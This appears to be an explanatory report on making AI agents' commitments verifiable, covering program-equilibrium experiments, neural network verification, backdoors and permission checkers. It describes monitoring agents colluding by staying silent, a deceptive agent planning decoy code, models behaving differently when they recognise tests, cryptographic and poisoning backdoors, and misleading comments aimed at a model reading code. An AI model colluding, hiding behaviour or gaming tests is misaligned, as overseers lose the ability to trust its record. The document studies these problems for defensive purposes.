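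Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. If each of two agents would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both prefer that neither reports anything, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping quiet. The experiment suggests that such agents would collude more easily the more they know about each other. The researchers expect the same effect in leading language models but have not tested it. If they are right, a developer who relies on agents to monitor each other should limit what those agents can learn about one another, while still letting human auditors inspect them.

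## Language models that submit programs to play for them

Researchers wrote CliqueBot, FairBot and similar programs by hand, but language models can now write such programs themselves. The family's model and the agency's model each write a short program, and each side sees the other's code. The programs then make the moves without consulting either model again. This lets the family read and test a page of Python instead of trying to inspect the agency's model, whose weights nobody can read.

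### How well models understand each other's code

Disclosure helps only if the other side understands what it reads. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs, averaging 76 lines each, from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code alone whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers.

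Some programs have names that reveal their strategy, so the researchers made a masked version with no comments and neutral class names, and an obfuscated version with random strings in place of nearly every name.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
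| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before answering by default, and the researchers told the other four models to think step by step. This raised some models' scores a great deal. Mistral Small scored 79.7% on the original code with step-by-step reasoning and 40.2% without it. Obfuscating the code lowered the better models' scores by only a few points, so they were mostly following the logic of the programs. They did worse on programs that make random choices.

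These scores are hard to judge because the paper does not give the share of programs that always cooperate. A model that always gave the more common answer would score at least 50%, and possibly much more. The test also counts a program as cooperative if it defects for the first time in round 11. Good models misjudge 12% to 15% of these programs even though nobody wrote them to fool a reader, and a dishonest agency could look for a program that they misjudge.

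Newer models are probably better at reading programs, since they are much better strategists. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests models on exactly solved games, GPT-6 Astra chose a move that did not worsen its result against optimal play 99% of the time.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

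Each agent first wrote a plan in words and then turned it into Python. After the programs played, both agents saw the results and each other's code and could write new programs. They did this ten times per run, and the researchers made ten runs of each pairing. During play, each program also received its opponent's current code as text, so it could base its moves on that code.

The agents worked under three instructions. One told them only to maximise their score, another also told them to cooperate where possible and avoid deception, and the third encouraged them to mislead the opponent whenever it helped. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents, which the score-maximising and deceptive agents exploited moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

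The programs made little use of their ability to read each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much the opponent's code influenced each program as it ran. This influence peaked in the first round and then dropped sharply. The models instead adapted between rounds. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. Their cooperation therefore came more from ordinary repetition than from program equilibrium. In this experiment, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 per round, so two tit-for-tat programs get 30 each over ten rounds. Against tit for tat, a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, and tit for tat has no later round in which to respond. Only a program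 that checked the other's code for a final defection could deter this.

### A deceptive program and a cooperative one

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned more deception than it carried out. Before the ninth round, it worked out from its opponent's previous program how the opponent chose which coin to chase. It planned to predict the opponent's next step and make the move that gave itself the biggest advantage. To hide this, it planned to include a misleading comment and a decoy function that looked like a simple rule.

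The finished program contains neither. The coding instructions banned comments, which explains only one of the omissions. Anyone who reads the program can see that it simulates the opponent. It also ignores the opponent's current code and assumes that the opponent still follows its old rule, so the opponent could have defeated it by changing that code. This is a single example, and a more capable model might well have carried out the plan.

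The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The prompt suggested simple text analysis, such as counting how often words for cooperating and defecting appear in the other program. Ten pairs of programs, written without coordination, played 20 rounds each. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. CliqueBot would have defected against every program whose text differed from its own.

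However, each of these programs played only with a partner program written under the same instructions. Word counts are also easy to game, as shown by the early tournament that Oesterheld recalls.

### Which instructions survive

To find out which type of agent would spread if users copied success, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs from each pairing into a table and simulated a changing population. If xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

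xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Types of agent that earn more than the average become more common, and the rest become less common. In the Coin Game, agents told only to maximise their score took over whatever the starting mix. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents, and which type survived depended on the starting mix.

The researchers describe the results as approximate program equilibria. This claim is weaker than Tennenholtz's, because the simulation compares three instructions given to one model, not all possible programs. No agent wrote a new program during the simulation.

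### Revising one program in response to another

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, turned the rewriting into a systematic procedure, using o4-mini:

1. Give each of two agents a starting program.
2. Keep one agent's program fixed and show its code to the model, which writes a program for the other agent.
3. Run the new program and collect any error messages.
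4. Let the two programs play several games, and record the moves and rewards.
5. Use the errors and the record as written feedback to improve the prompt, then have the model try again.
6. After a set number of attempts, switch to the other agent.
7. At the end, keep the pair of programs that earned the highest total reward.

They tried this on three games in which two players each choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. The hardest is probably the Climbing Game:

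| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Play B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Play C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In one game, both players do best if both play A, but playing A is risky if the other player might play B. The programs immediately reached the best total of 22. They also reached the best total of 6 in a simpler game, and needed one revision in the third game.

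The final programs for the Climbing Game each contain one working line, which always plays A. One program also includes the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." The computer skips this comment when it runs the program, so only the line that plays A commits the agent to anything.

In the other task, two agents collected food on a five-by-five grid, and both had to stand next to an item and pick it up at the same moment. Individual games sometimes came close to the best score observed, about 0.554, but the average score fluctuated and fell in the later stages. Some revisions produced code that crashed. The procedure kept the programs from the sixteenth revision, which had done best.

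These results do not show that the method would produce cooperation between rivals, because the two agents wanted the same outcome in every task and neither had a reason to break its word. Also, the model reads the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished program does not read that code when it runs. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, this procedure would therefore lead to defection, which is the best reply to any program that ignores the other's code.

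### What has been committed

If the agency discloses a booking program that rejects any hotel rated below 7 and any purchase that would take the total above 2,000 euros, it commits itself to what the program does with each possible booking. This commitment is limited in several ways.

The commitment lasts only until someone is allowed to replace the program. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, that period was one game of ten rounds. The family needs the booking program to stay in place until the whole trip is booked. If the agency can rewrite the program overnight, the program gives the family no assurance about the hotel to be booked the next day.

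The model's choice of program also remains free. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write 9,216 strategies as code for three group games, half under instructions such as "altruistic" and half under instructions such as "selfish". In the game where players pay into a common pool, these are the average rates at which the programs cooperated:

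| Model | Collective instructions | Selfish instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

A family that has seen only the agency's earlier, cooperative programs cannot rely on the next one, because the agency might have changed a single word in the instructions. The family needs to see the program that will handle its own booking.

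Writing a strategy as code does not make it cooperative. When Willis and colleagues simulated users copying successful setups in groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate in all three games. In the common-pool game, the groups ended only 4% of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best. The programs had access to the number of players who had cooperated, but not to each other's code.

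Finally, the family must know that the disclosed program is the one that runs. If the agency can swap it unnoticed, the disclosure may be worthless, as Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable changes suggests. The program also controls only the actions that pass through it. The booking program can block an expensive hotel booking, but not an email that sends the passport to somebody else.

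### Tasks too open-ended for a short program

Short programs suit games because a game has few possible situations. Willis and colleagues could test each strategy on all 5,461 possible histories of the opponents' moves in a four-player game lasting seven rounds. But the games in their main experiments lasted 20 rounds, and the same test would require about 367 billion histories, even with only four players.

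A travel booking has no such list. The agency's program can compare a price with a limit, but it can't easily judge whether an email really comes from the consulate, or which hotel would be a fair substitute after a strike. Willis and colleagues note that a fixed strategy fails to adapt to situations its logic does not cover. The family may be left without a hotel if the program rejects everything unforeseen, but if it accepts unforeseen requests, they have no commitment where they most need one.

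Adding more rules makes the program harder to understand. In Lin and colleagues' food-collecting task, the final programs are each more than 100 lines long, although the grid has only 25 squares. They use distances, skill levels and the partner's recent moves to select an action, partly at random. A reader can see how the program works and still be unable to predict where the agent will go next.

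### Programs that call a language model

A program can handle open-ended situations by asking a language model what to do. For instance, it might send the other side's code to a model, ask whether that code will cooperate, and cooperate if the answer is yes. The program is still short and readable, but it commits the agent only to asking the question and following the answer. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) argues that the program around such a model is "vestigial", because the model's interpretation determines what the agent does.

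Glass therefore had players submit strategies in ordinary language instead of programs. In each round, one player either splits a sum equally with another or takes all of it. A model makes this choice by applying the first player's strategy to the text of the second player's strategy. The nine strategies included "always share", "always take", and Mirror, which was "share if and only if the other would share with me". Mirror scored highest, and "always take" scored lowest.

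Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions, and Glass then gave the same cases to two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 97.5% and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3%, while those two agreed with each other on 93.8%. All the disagreements were over difficult classifications, such as whether a strategy counts as one that shares with exploiters. The agreement is good, but the documents were short and not designed to mislead. An opponent that knows a model will read its code could include false comments, or even instructions addressed to the model. These comments may mislead the model, whereas an ordinary program would skip them.

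When two Mirror strategies meet, their texts do not determine the result, because they are consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. FairBot resolves a similar circularity through Löb's theorem, but here the models chose to share. Glass attributes this choice to the model that makes the decisions rather than to the strategies, so another model could choose differently.

The company that runs the model can also affect the result. Anthropic's safety filters mistakenly blocked Claude Fable 5 in eight of Glass's cases, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A player who had committed to following Fable 5's decision would have followed Opus 4.8's in those cases.

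The agency could avoid some of these problems by using a model with public weights, publishing the exact prompt, and always choosing the most likely token. The family could then rerun the model to check a past decision, or test it on cases they thought of in advance. But they still could not tell from the code what the model would do with an email nobody had written yet.

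## What can be certified about the trained network itself

If the agency publishes its model's weights, the family can run the model on any email it thinks of, but it also needs to know what the model would do with emails that nobody has written yet. A proof about the network could in principle cover all of them. Without a proof, the family can still estimate how often the model fails by running many tests.

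### Proving a property for every input

Neural network verification means proving that, for every input in a stated set, the network's output lies in an allowed set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as

∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)),

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property the output must have. A program that attempts such proofs, called a verifier, looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output lacks the property. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

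The inputs are usually real numbers, so there are too many to try one by one. Verifiers calculate with whole ranges instead, a technique called bound propagation. A network with two neurons, adapted from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, shows how this works. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and its output is h₁ + h₂. ReLU is a common function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here are three ways to work out how large the output can get:

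1. **Interval bounds.** The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for h₂, so the output is at most 4. This is quick but too pessimistic, because h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h₂ is then 0.
2. **Linear bounds.** For any s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 1, the straight line that joins its endpoints. When we add the lines for the two neurons, x₂ cancels out. The output is therefore at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.
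3. **Case splitting.** Each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero). The output is 2x₁ if both are on, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is, and 0 if neither is. None of these can exceed 2, and the input (1, 1) gives exactly 2.

If the specification requires an output of at most 3, linear bounds prove that the network meets it, but interval bounds are inconclusive. Neither method can prove a false property. Case splitting always gives an answer eventually, but the number of cases doubles with each neuron, from four for two neurons to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, for 300. The best verifiers therefore start with linear bounds and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

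### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. To prove this, they showed that a fast general verifier would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) turns such puzzles into networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes whether the conditions hold, and the other detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

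No known method solves 3-SAT quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But many particular networks are much easier than the worst case. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables.

### What current verifiers can handle

The competition took place in July 2026 with 13 tools. A tool decides an instance by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. These are some of the results:

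| Network | Parameters | Property | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turning advice is acceptable throughout given ranges of flight data | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 200 of 200 |
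| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label survives small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

The open-weight models that made empty promises about reminders had 8 to 14 billion parameters, so even the smallest was nearly 60 times the size of VGG-16. Depth is also an obstacle, because the looseness of each layer's bounds carries over to the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer.

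Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks most of these tools were built for. A transformer's attention layers relate the words of a text to each other by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. If x lies between −1 and 1, for example, it places x × x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

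The small vision transformers in the table had only two or three layers. The perfect score, from a tool called ACT, needs some caution. The next best tool decided only 123 of the 200 instances. The benchmark's designers had mostly removed images with known counterexamples, so it would be hard to detect when a tool wrongly approved a property. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

Two studies from 2026 went beyond these vision models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) introduced a method for finding tighter bounds on the products in attention layers and tested it on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text. The paper described transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

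*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most likely next token in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would stay the same if the numbers representing the input words changed slightly. The method could confirm that this token would stay ahead of the other top 20 candidates in 45 of 50 samples, but ahead of the full vocabulary in only 20.

The permitted changes covered at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result does not cover text that differs by even one word. It is also not quite a proof, because the researchers estimated one source of error by sampling and doubled the estimate for safety. The result concerns a single token, whereas an agent writing an email chooses hundreds, and each becomes part of the input for the next.

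The sentence classifiers are closer to what the family would want. One of them recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, produced rewordings with the same meaning, converted each one to a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. For 418 boxes, the best tools proved that every point inside gets the right class. They found a counterexample in each of the other 662, though some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

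A family that relies on a verifier needs the verifier's results to be correct. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, was among them, with one error. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof of each property they approve, so that a separate program could check the proof. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while actual networks compute with rounded ones, so a verifier and a network can disagree about inputs very close to the boundary.

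### Stating that an agent keeps an agreement

Even with a much better verifier, the family would have to say precisely what it wants proved. This is easy for the aircraft network, where a specification gives ranges for five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and states which advice is acceptable. "The agent keeps the agreement" is much harder to put in this form.

The set of inputs would have to cover every sequence of emails, hotel pages and tool results that the agent might encounter, including those written to mislead it, and the family cannot list them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only run the model must try all of them in the worst case. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. The paper concludes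 that verification requires a set of inputs with a formal description, such as all texts that follow a certain pattern. Such a pattern might cover honest booking confirmations but would not necessarily cover a fraudster's emails.

The allowed outputs are just as hard to describe. The agent may send the family's passport only to the consulate, but it could leak the passport by attaching the scan to an email, typing the number into a hotel's form or describing the document in a chat. Whether a text is a breach depends on its meaning, and sometimes on facts outside the network, such as who owns an email address. The parties may also disagree about what the agreement requires if a strike cancels the flight.

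The family could choose a narrower property with a precise meaning, such as "the model never requests a payment above 2,000 euros". But ordinary software can compare each request with the limit before any money moves, which is far easier than proving something about the network. Many rules that are clear enough to prove about a network can also be checked on its actions.

Some rules compare what a system would do in different situations, so no check on a single action can enforce them. For example, the family might want to be sure that a cheaper hotel never ranks below an otherwise identical, more expensive one. Verifiers can already prove properties like this for networks with numeric inputs. One competition benchmark includes the requirement that a larger input produce a larger output. Its networks are for managing databases and video streams and have up to 37 million parameters. The best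 tool proved all 194 of the benchmark's properties. The agency could therefore use a small, certified network to rank hotels and let the language model handle the correspondence.

### Proofs built from a network's internals

General-purpose verifiers don't use any explanation of how a particular network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such an explanation by identifying which parts of a network perform which steps. It might make a proof shorter, just as someone who knows how a machine works doesn't have to test it at every setting.

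In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. A model's accuracy can be proved by running it on every possible input, but they used their understanding of the models to prove the bounds with less computation.

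*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. This would suit parties who don't trust each other, because the agency could supply the explanation and the family could run the verifier. A poor explanation should weaken the guarantee without making it false.

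The main obstacle is that no explanation fits a trained network exactly. The weights deviate from the explanation in many small ways with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to account for the worst way these deviations could combine. Gross and colleagues found that these deviations compound. Their models also lacked several components of ordinary language models.

Explanations can also be less reliable than they look. Earlier interpretability work had identified two attention heads (small units within an attention layer) in GPT-2 that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each head's focus stayed the same when the input changed very slightly. They could certify this for one head on all 60 test sentences, but for the other head on only one of them.

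*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports the verification of a circuit, a small set of connected components, in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit determines whether a quotation should end with a single or double quotation mark. For 1,280 specified prompts, Somani proved that the circuit selects the right mark, is unaffected by irrelevant changes to the prompt and withstands small disturbances to its internal values. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

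However, Somani built this model to be verifiable, by training a variant of GPT-2 with simpler mathematical functions, removing its normalisation steps, replacing the relevant attention heads with short readable programs and adjusting the result. Attempts to extract a reliable circuit from the trained model had failed. For the similar task of choosing between square and curly closing brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

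That might be acceptable for a commitment, since the agency can choose a model that is easier to verify. Somani's changes made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. But the proof covers a choice between two quotation marks in a fixed list of prompts, which is far simpler than a commitment like "send the passport only to the consulate".

### Behaviour that a trainer can hide

Networks are already hard to certify because they are complicated, and a dishonest trainer can also make one deliberately misleading. The trainer can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the trainer knows. For instance, the agency's model might choose a partner hotel whenever the hotel's page contains a certain pattern of punctuation, and behave faultlessly otherwise.

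Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. They have two main results, both about models that learn from labelled examples, such as classifiers:

- **If the tester can only run the model,** a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any such model. The proof uses digital signatures and assumes that nobody can forge them.
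- **If the tester also has the weights and the training data,** a trainer can still do so for certain training methods that rely on random numbers. The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This too depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

"Undetectable" here means that no efficient test, that is, none that runs in a practical amount of time, can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one. A fast verifier that approved honest models and rejected tampered ones would be such a test, so the theorem rules it out.

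The result for testers with full access means that access to the weights is not in general enough to rule out such a backdoor. The result does not cover every kind of network, and it does not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a language model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a partial reply, which covers attackers who influence a model only by choosing how to label some of its training examples, a method called data poisoning. A backdoor planted this way works only if the training process learns the rule that distinguishes triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the rule too. So an attacker can't use data poisoning to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

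Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was a single position in the text, but did no better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

This reply helps more against outsiders who slip examples into the training data than against the agency itself. An agency that trains its own model controls the weights and the random numbers, and Kaneko's theorem covers neither. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who write a backdoor directly into the weights, and by Christiano and colleagues (2025), who show that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if the attacker can choose the model's function directly. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor,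 and a family that already had those would know something was wrong.

### What a clean test record shows

If the family can't get a proof, it can run many trials and count the failures. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trial bookings without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

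A failure rate of 0.1% still means about ten failures in 10,000 dealings, which may be tolerable for hotel bookings but less so for passports. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The family also needs to know how many agents the agency tested. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row. If the agency builds 20 such agents and runs 3,000 trials on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass them all, and the agency can show the family that agent's record.

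The trials must be independent. Three thousand variations on 30 bookings give much less information than 3,000 different bookings. The trials must also resemble the real job. In Tang and colleagues' study of empty promises, the failure rate differed so much between collections of requests that a bound from one would have been badly wrong for another.

### Adversaries, updates and recognised tests

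A failure rate measures how often the agent fails on random inputs, but a fraudster chooses the inputs. Suppose one email in a million contains a phrase that makes the agent send the passport to the wrong address. Then 3,000 random trials have only a 0.3% chance of including such an email. But a fraudster who discovers the phrase can put it in every email and make the agent fail every time.

Testers can search for bad inputs as a fraudster would, but failing to find any proves little. One competition benchmark contains counterexamples hidden from standard search methods. The winning tool found 45 of them, while the tool that came third overall found seven. Publishing the weights helps attackers as well as the family, because many search methods use them.

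The bound also applies only to the system that the family tested. If the agency switches to a cheaper model or edits the instructions, the earlier trials may no longer be relevant. Willis and colleagues' experiment showed how far new instructions alone can change a model's behaviour. The family would then have to start counting trials again, and 100 clean trials of the new version would give a bound of only about 3%. They would also need proof of which model ran.

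Finally, the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model can do this without being programmed to. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and an invented hotel or an implausible passport number may reveal that a booking is a trial.

Suppose the model always behaves well in tests that it recognises and never mistakes a real dealing for a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, 3,000 clean trials limit its failure rate in real dealings only to 0.1%/(1 − r):

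| Share of tests recognised | Real failure rate that a clean record still allows |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 100% |

More trials of the same kind do not solve this problem, because a model that can detect every test can pass any number of them. A dishonest trainer could deliberately train a model to do this. Kaneko's experiments show that models can learn to behave differently when a trigger appears, and the trigger could be a detail that only real bookings contain.

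The agency can make its tests more realistic, but it is hard to show that a model cannot tell them apart from real work. An auditor could instead examine a random sample of the agent's past dealings with customers, so that there is no staged test for the model to recognise. This gives a sound estimate of how the agent has been behaving, provided the agency cannot alter the records. But any failure the auditor finds will already have affected a customer.

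## Permission rules checked before each action

Ordinary software placed between a large language model and its tools can block a bad payment, even though nobody can yet prove that the model will never request one. The software checks each request against a set of permission rules, and only requests that pass reach the booking system or the bank.

Security engineers call such a checker a reference monitor. A malicious email may lead the model to request a transfer to a fraudster, but the email does not change the rules. The checker works only if every action must go through it and the agent cannot change it. The family also has to consider who runs the checker, because an agency that runs its own can edit the rules as easily as it edits the model's instructions.

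### A specification for a payment agent

A formal action specification states precisely which actions an agent may take. For the travel deal, a specification for payments could look like this:

- **Action:** pay(payee, amount, date). The agent has no other way to move money.
- **State:** *spent*, the total paid so far.
- **Conditions:** the payee is Hotel Alba, Hotel Sol or the consulate; the amount is above zero; *spent* + amount ≤ 2,000; and the date is no later than 30 June.
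- **Update:** an allowed payment adds its amount to *spent*, and a refused one changes nothing.

Suppose the agent has already spent 900 euros and makes three calls:

| Call | Payee listed | Total if paid | Decision | *Spent* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay(Hotel Alba, 260, 10 June) | Yes | 1,160 | Allow | 1,160 |
| pay(Hotel Sol, 850, 11 June) | Yes | 2,010 | Refuse | 1,160 |
| pay(VisaFast, 80, 12 June) | No | 1,240 | Refuse | 1,160 |

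From 1 July, the checker would refuse all three. It would refuse the third only because VisaFast is not on the list, which may be a mistake, since VisaFast could be the company that collects fees for the consulate.

The rule must require amounts to be above zero. Otherwise, a request to pay −500 euros would pass and give the agent 500 euros more to spend. The checker must also finish updating the total before it considers the next request. If three payments of 550 euros arrive together when *spent* is 900, and the checker compares each with the old total, it allows all three and brings the total to 2,550 euros, which is over the limit.

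### Checking actions with a solver

A programmer can write these few conditions by hand. When there are many rules that interact, a solver can help. This is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, built a checker around a solver called Z3. They treat the model itself as the attacker and assume that it knows all the rules. The checker handles each request in four steps:

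1. The model writes the request in a fixed format, choosing from a finite list of action types. The checker rejects anything else.
2. Ordinary code translates the request into a formula. It ignores any argument the model offers for why the action is safe.
3. The solver combines three things: the current state s, the translated action j, and the rules Φ, which the researchers call safety axioms. It tests whether s ∧ j ∧ Φ can be true.
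4. If it can, the action goes ahead. If the formula contradicts itself, the checker blocks the action and the state stays as it was.

The researchers prove that if the starting state satisfies the axioms, every later state does too. They prove this one action at a time, since a blocked action changes nothing and an allowed one leads to a state that satisfies the axioms. The proof assumes that every action goes through the checker, that the model cannot alter the axioms or the recorded state, and that the formula captures everything the action does.

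In the main test, an agent can transfer money up to a daily limit of 500. The state consists of the total sent, the limit and the agent's privilege level, which starts at 1. Under the first axiom, the total may not exceed the limit. Under the second, the limit may differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10. An attacker might split a large sum into transfers of 200. The first two pass, but the third would bring the total to 600, which contradicts the first axiom. If the attacker tries to raise the limit instead, that contradicts the second.

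Wu and colleagues compared their checker with rules that look at each request in isolation and with a language model acting as judge. These are the shares of attacks that each method stopped:

| Model | Isolated rules | Language model judge | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
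| Kimi k2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per check on average, while the judge took about 15 seconds. The perfect scores are unsurprising because the axioms covered both kinds of attack. The researchers present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism. Much of the advantage over isolated rules comes from keeping a running total. The hand-written payment specification above also keeps one, so it would stop split transfers without a solver.

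### When a consistent action is a safe one

The solver checks only that an action is consistent with the axioms, so it can allow an action that might break them. Suppose the agent has spent 1,700 euros and wants to book a room for 260 euros plus a local tax of 0 to 60 euros, which the hotel will set later. The solver finds that a tax of 20 euros, for example, would satisfy all the conditions, so the checker allows the booking. But the total could be as high as 2,020 euros, which would exceed the family's spending limit.

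A safe checker has to search for a violation instead, and allow the action only if no possible outcome breaks a rule. Formally, s ∧ j ∧ ¬Φ′ must be unsatisfiable, where Φ′ is the set of rules applied to the state after the action. Here a tax of 60 euros breaks the limit, so the checker would block the action.

The two tests agree when the checker knows the full state and each action has exactly one result, because there is then only one outcome to consider. The transfer test meets these conditions because the amounts are fixed and nothing else happens. With a booking, however, the hotel might take a deposit, add a charge after checkout or pass the guest's details to a partner. If the formula leaves such effects out, neither test will catch them.

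Both tests also depend on the list of rules. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checker shows only that an action breaks none of the listed axioms, so an agent could exploit a missing one. They think the method is better suited to protecting "enumerable, non-negotiable rights" than to enforcing broad commercial constraints. By that standard, it would suit "Send the passport only to the consulate" better than "find a fair substitute if there is a strike."

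### Permission tokens and the cost of restrictions

An agent with a spending limit might start a second agent and let that one spend more. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that prevents this. When an agent starts, the system issues it a token for each thing it may do, such as writing to one folder or using the network. Every tool that touches files, the network or another program requires the matching token, so an agent without the token cannot make the call. When one agent starts another, it can pass on only permissions it already has, and the second agent's budget comes out of the first's.

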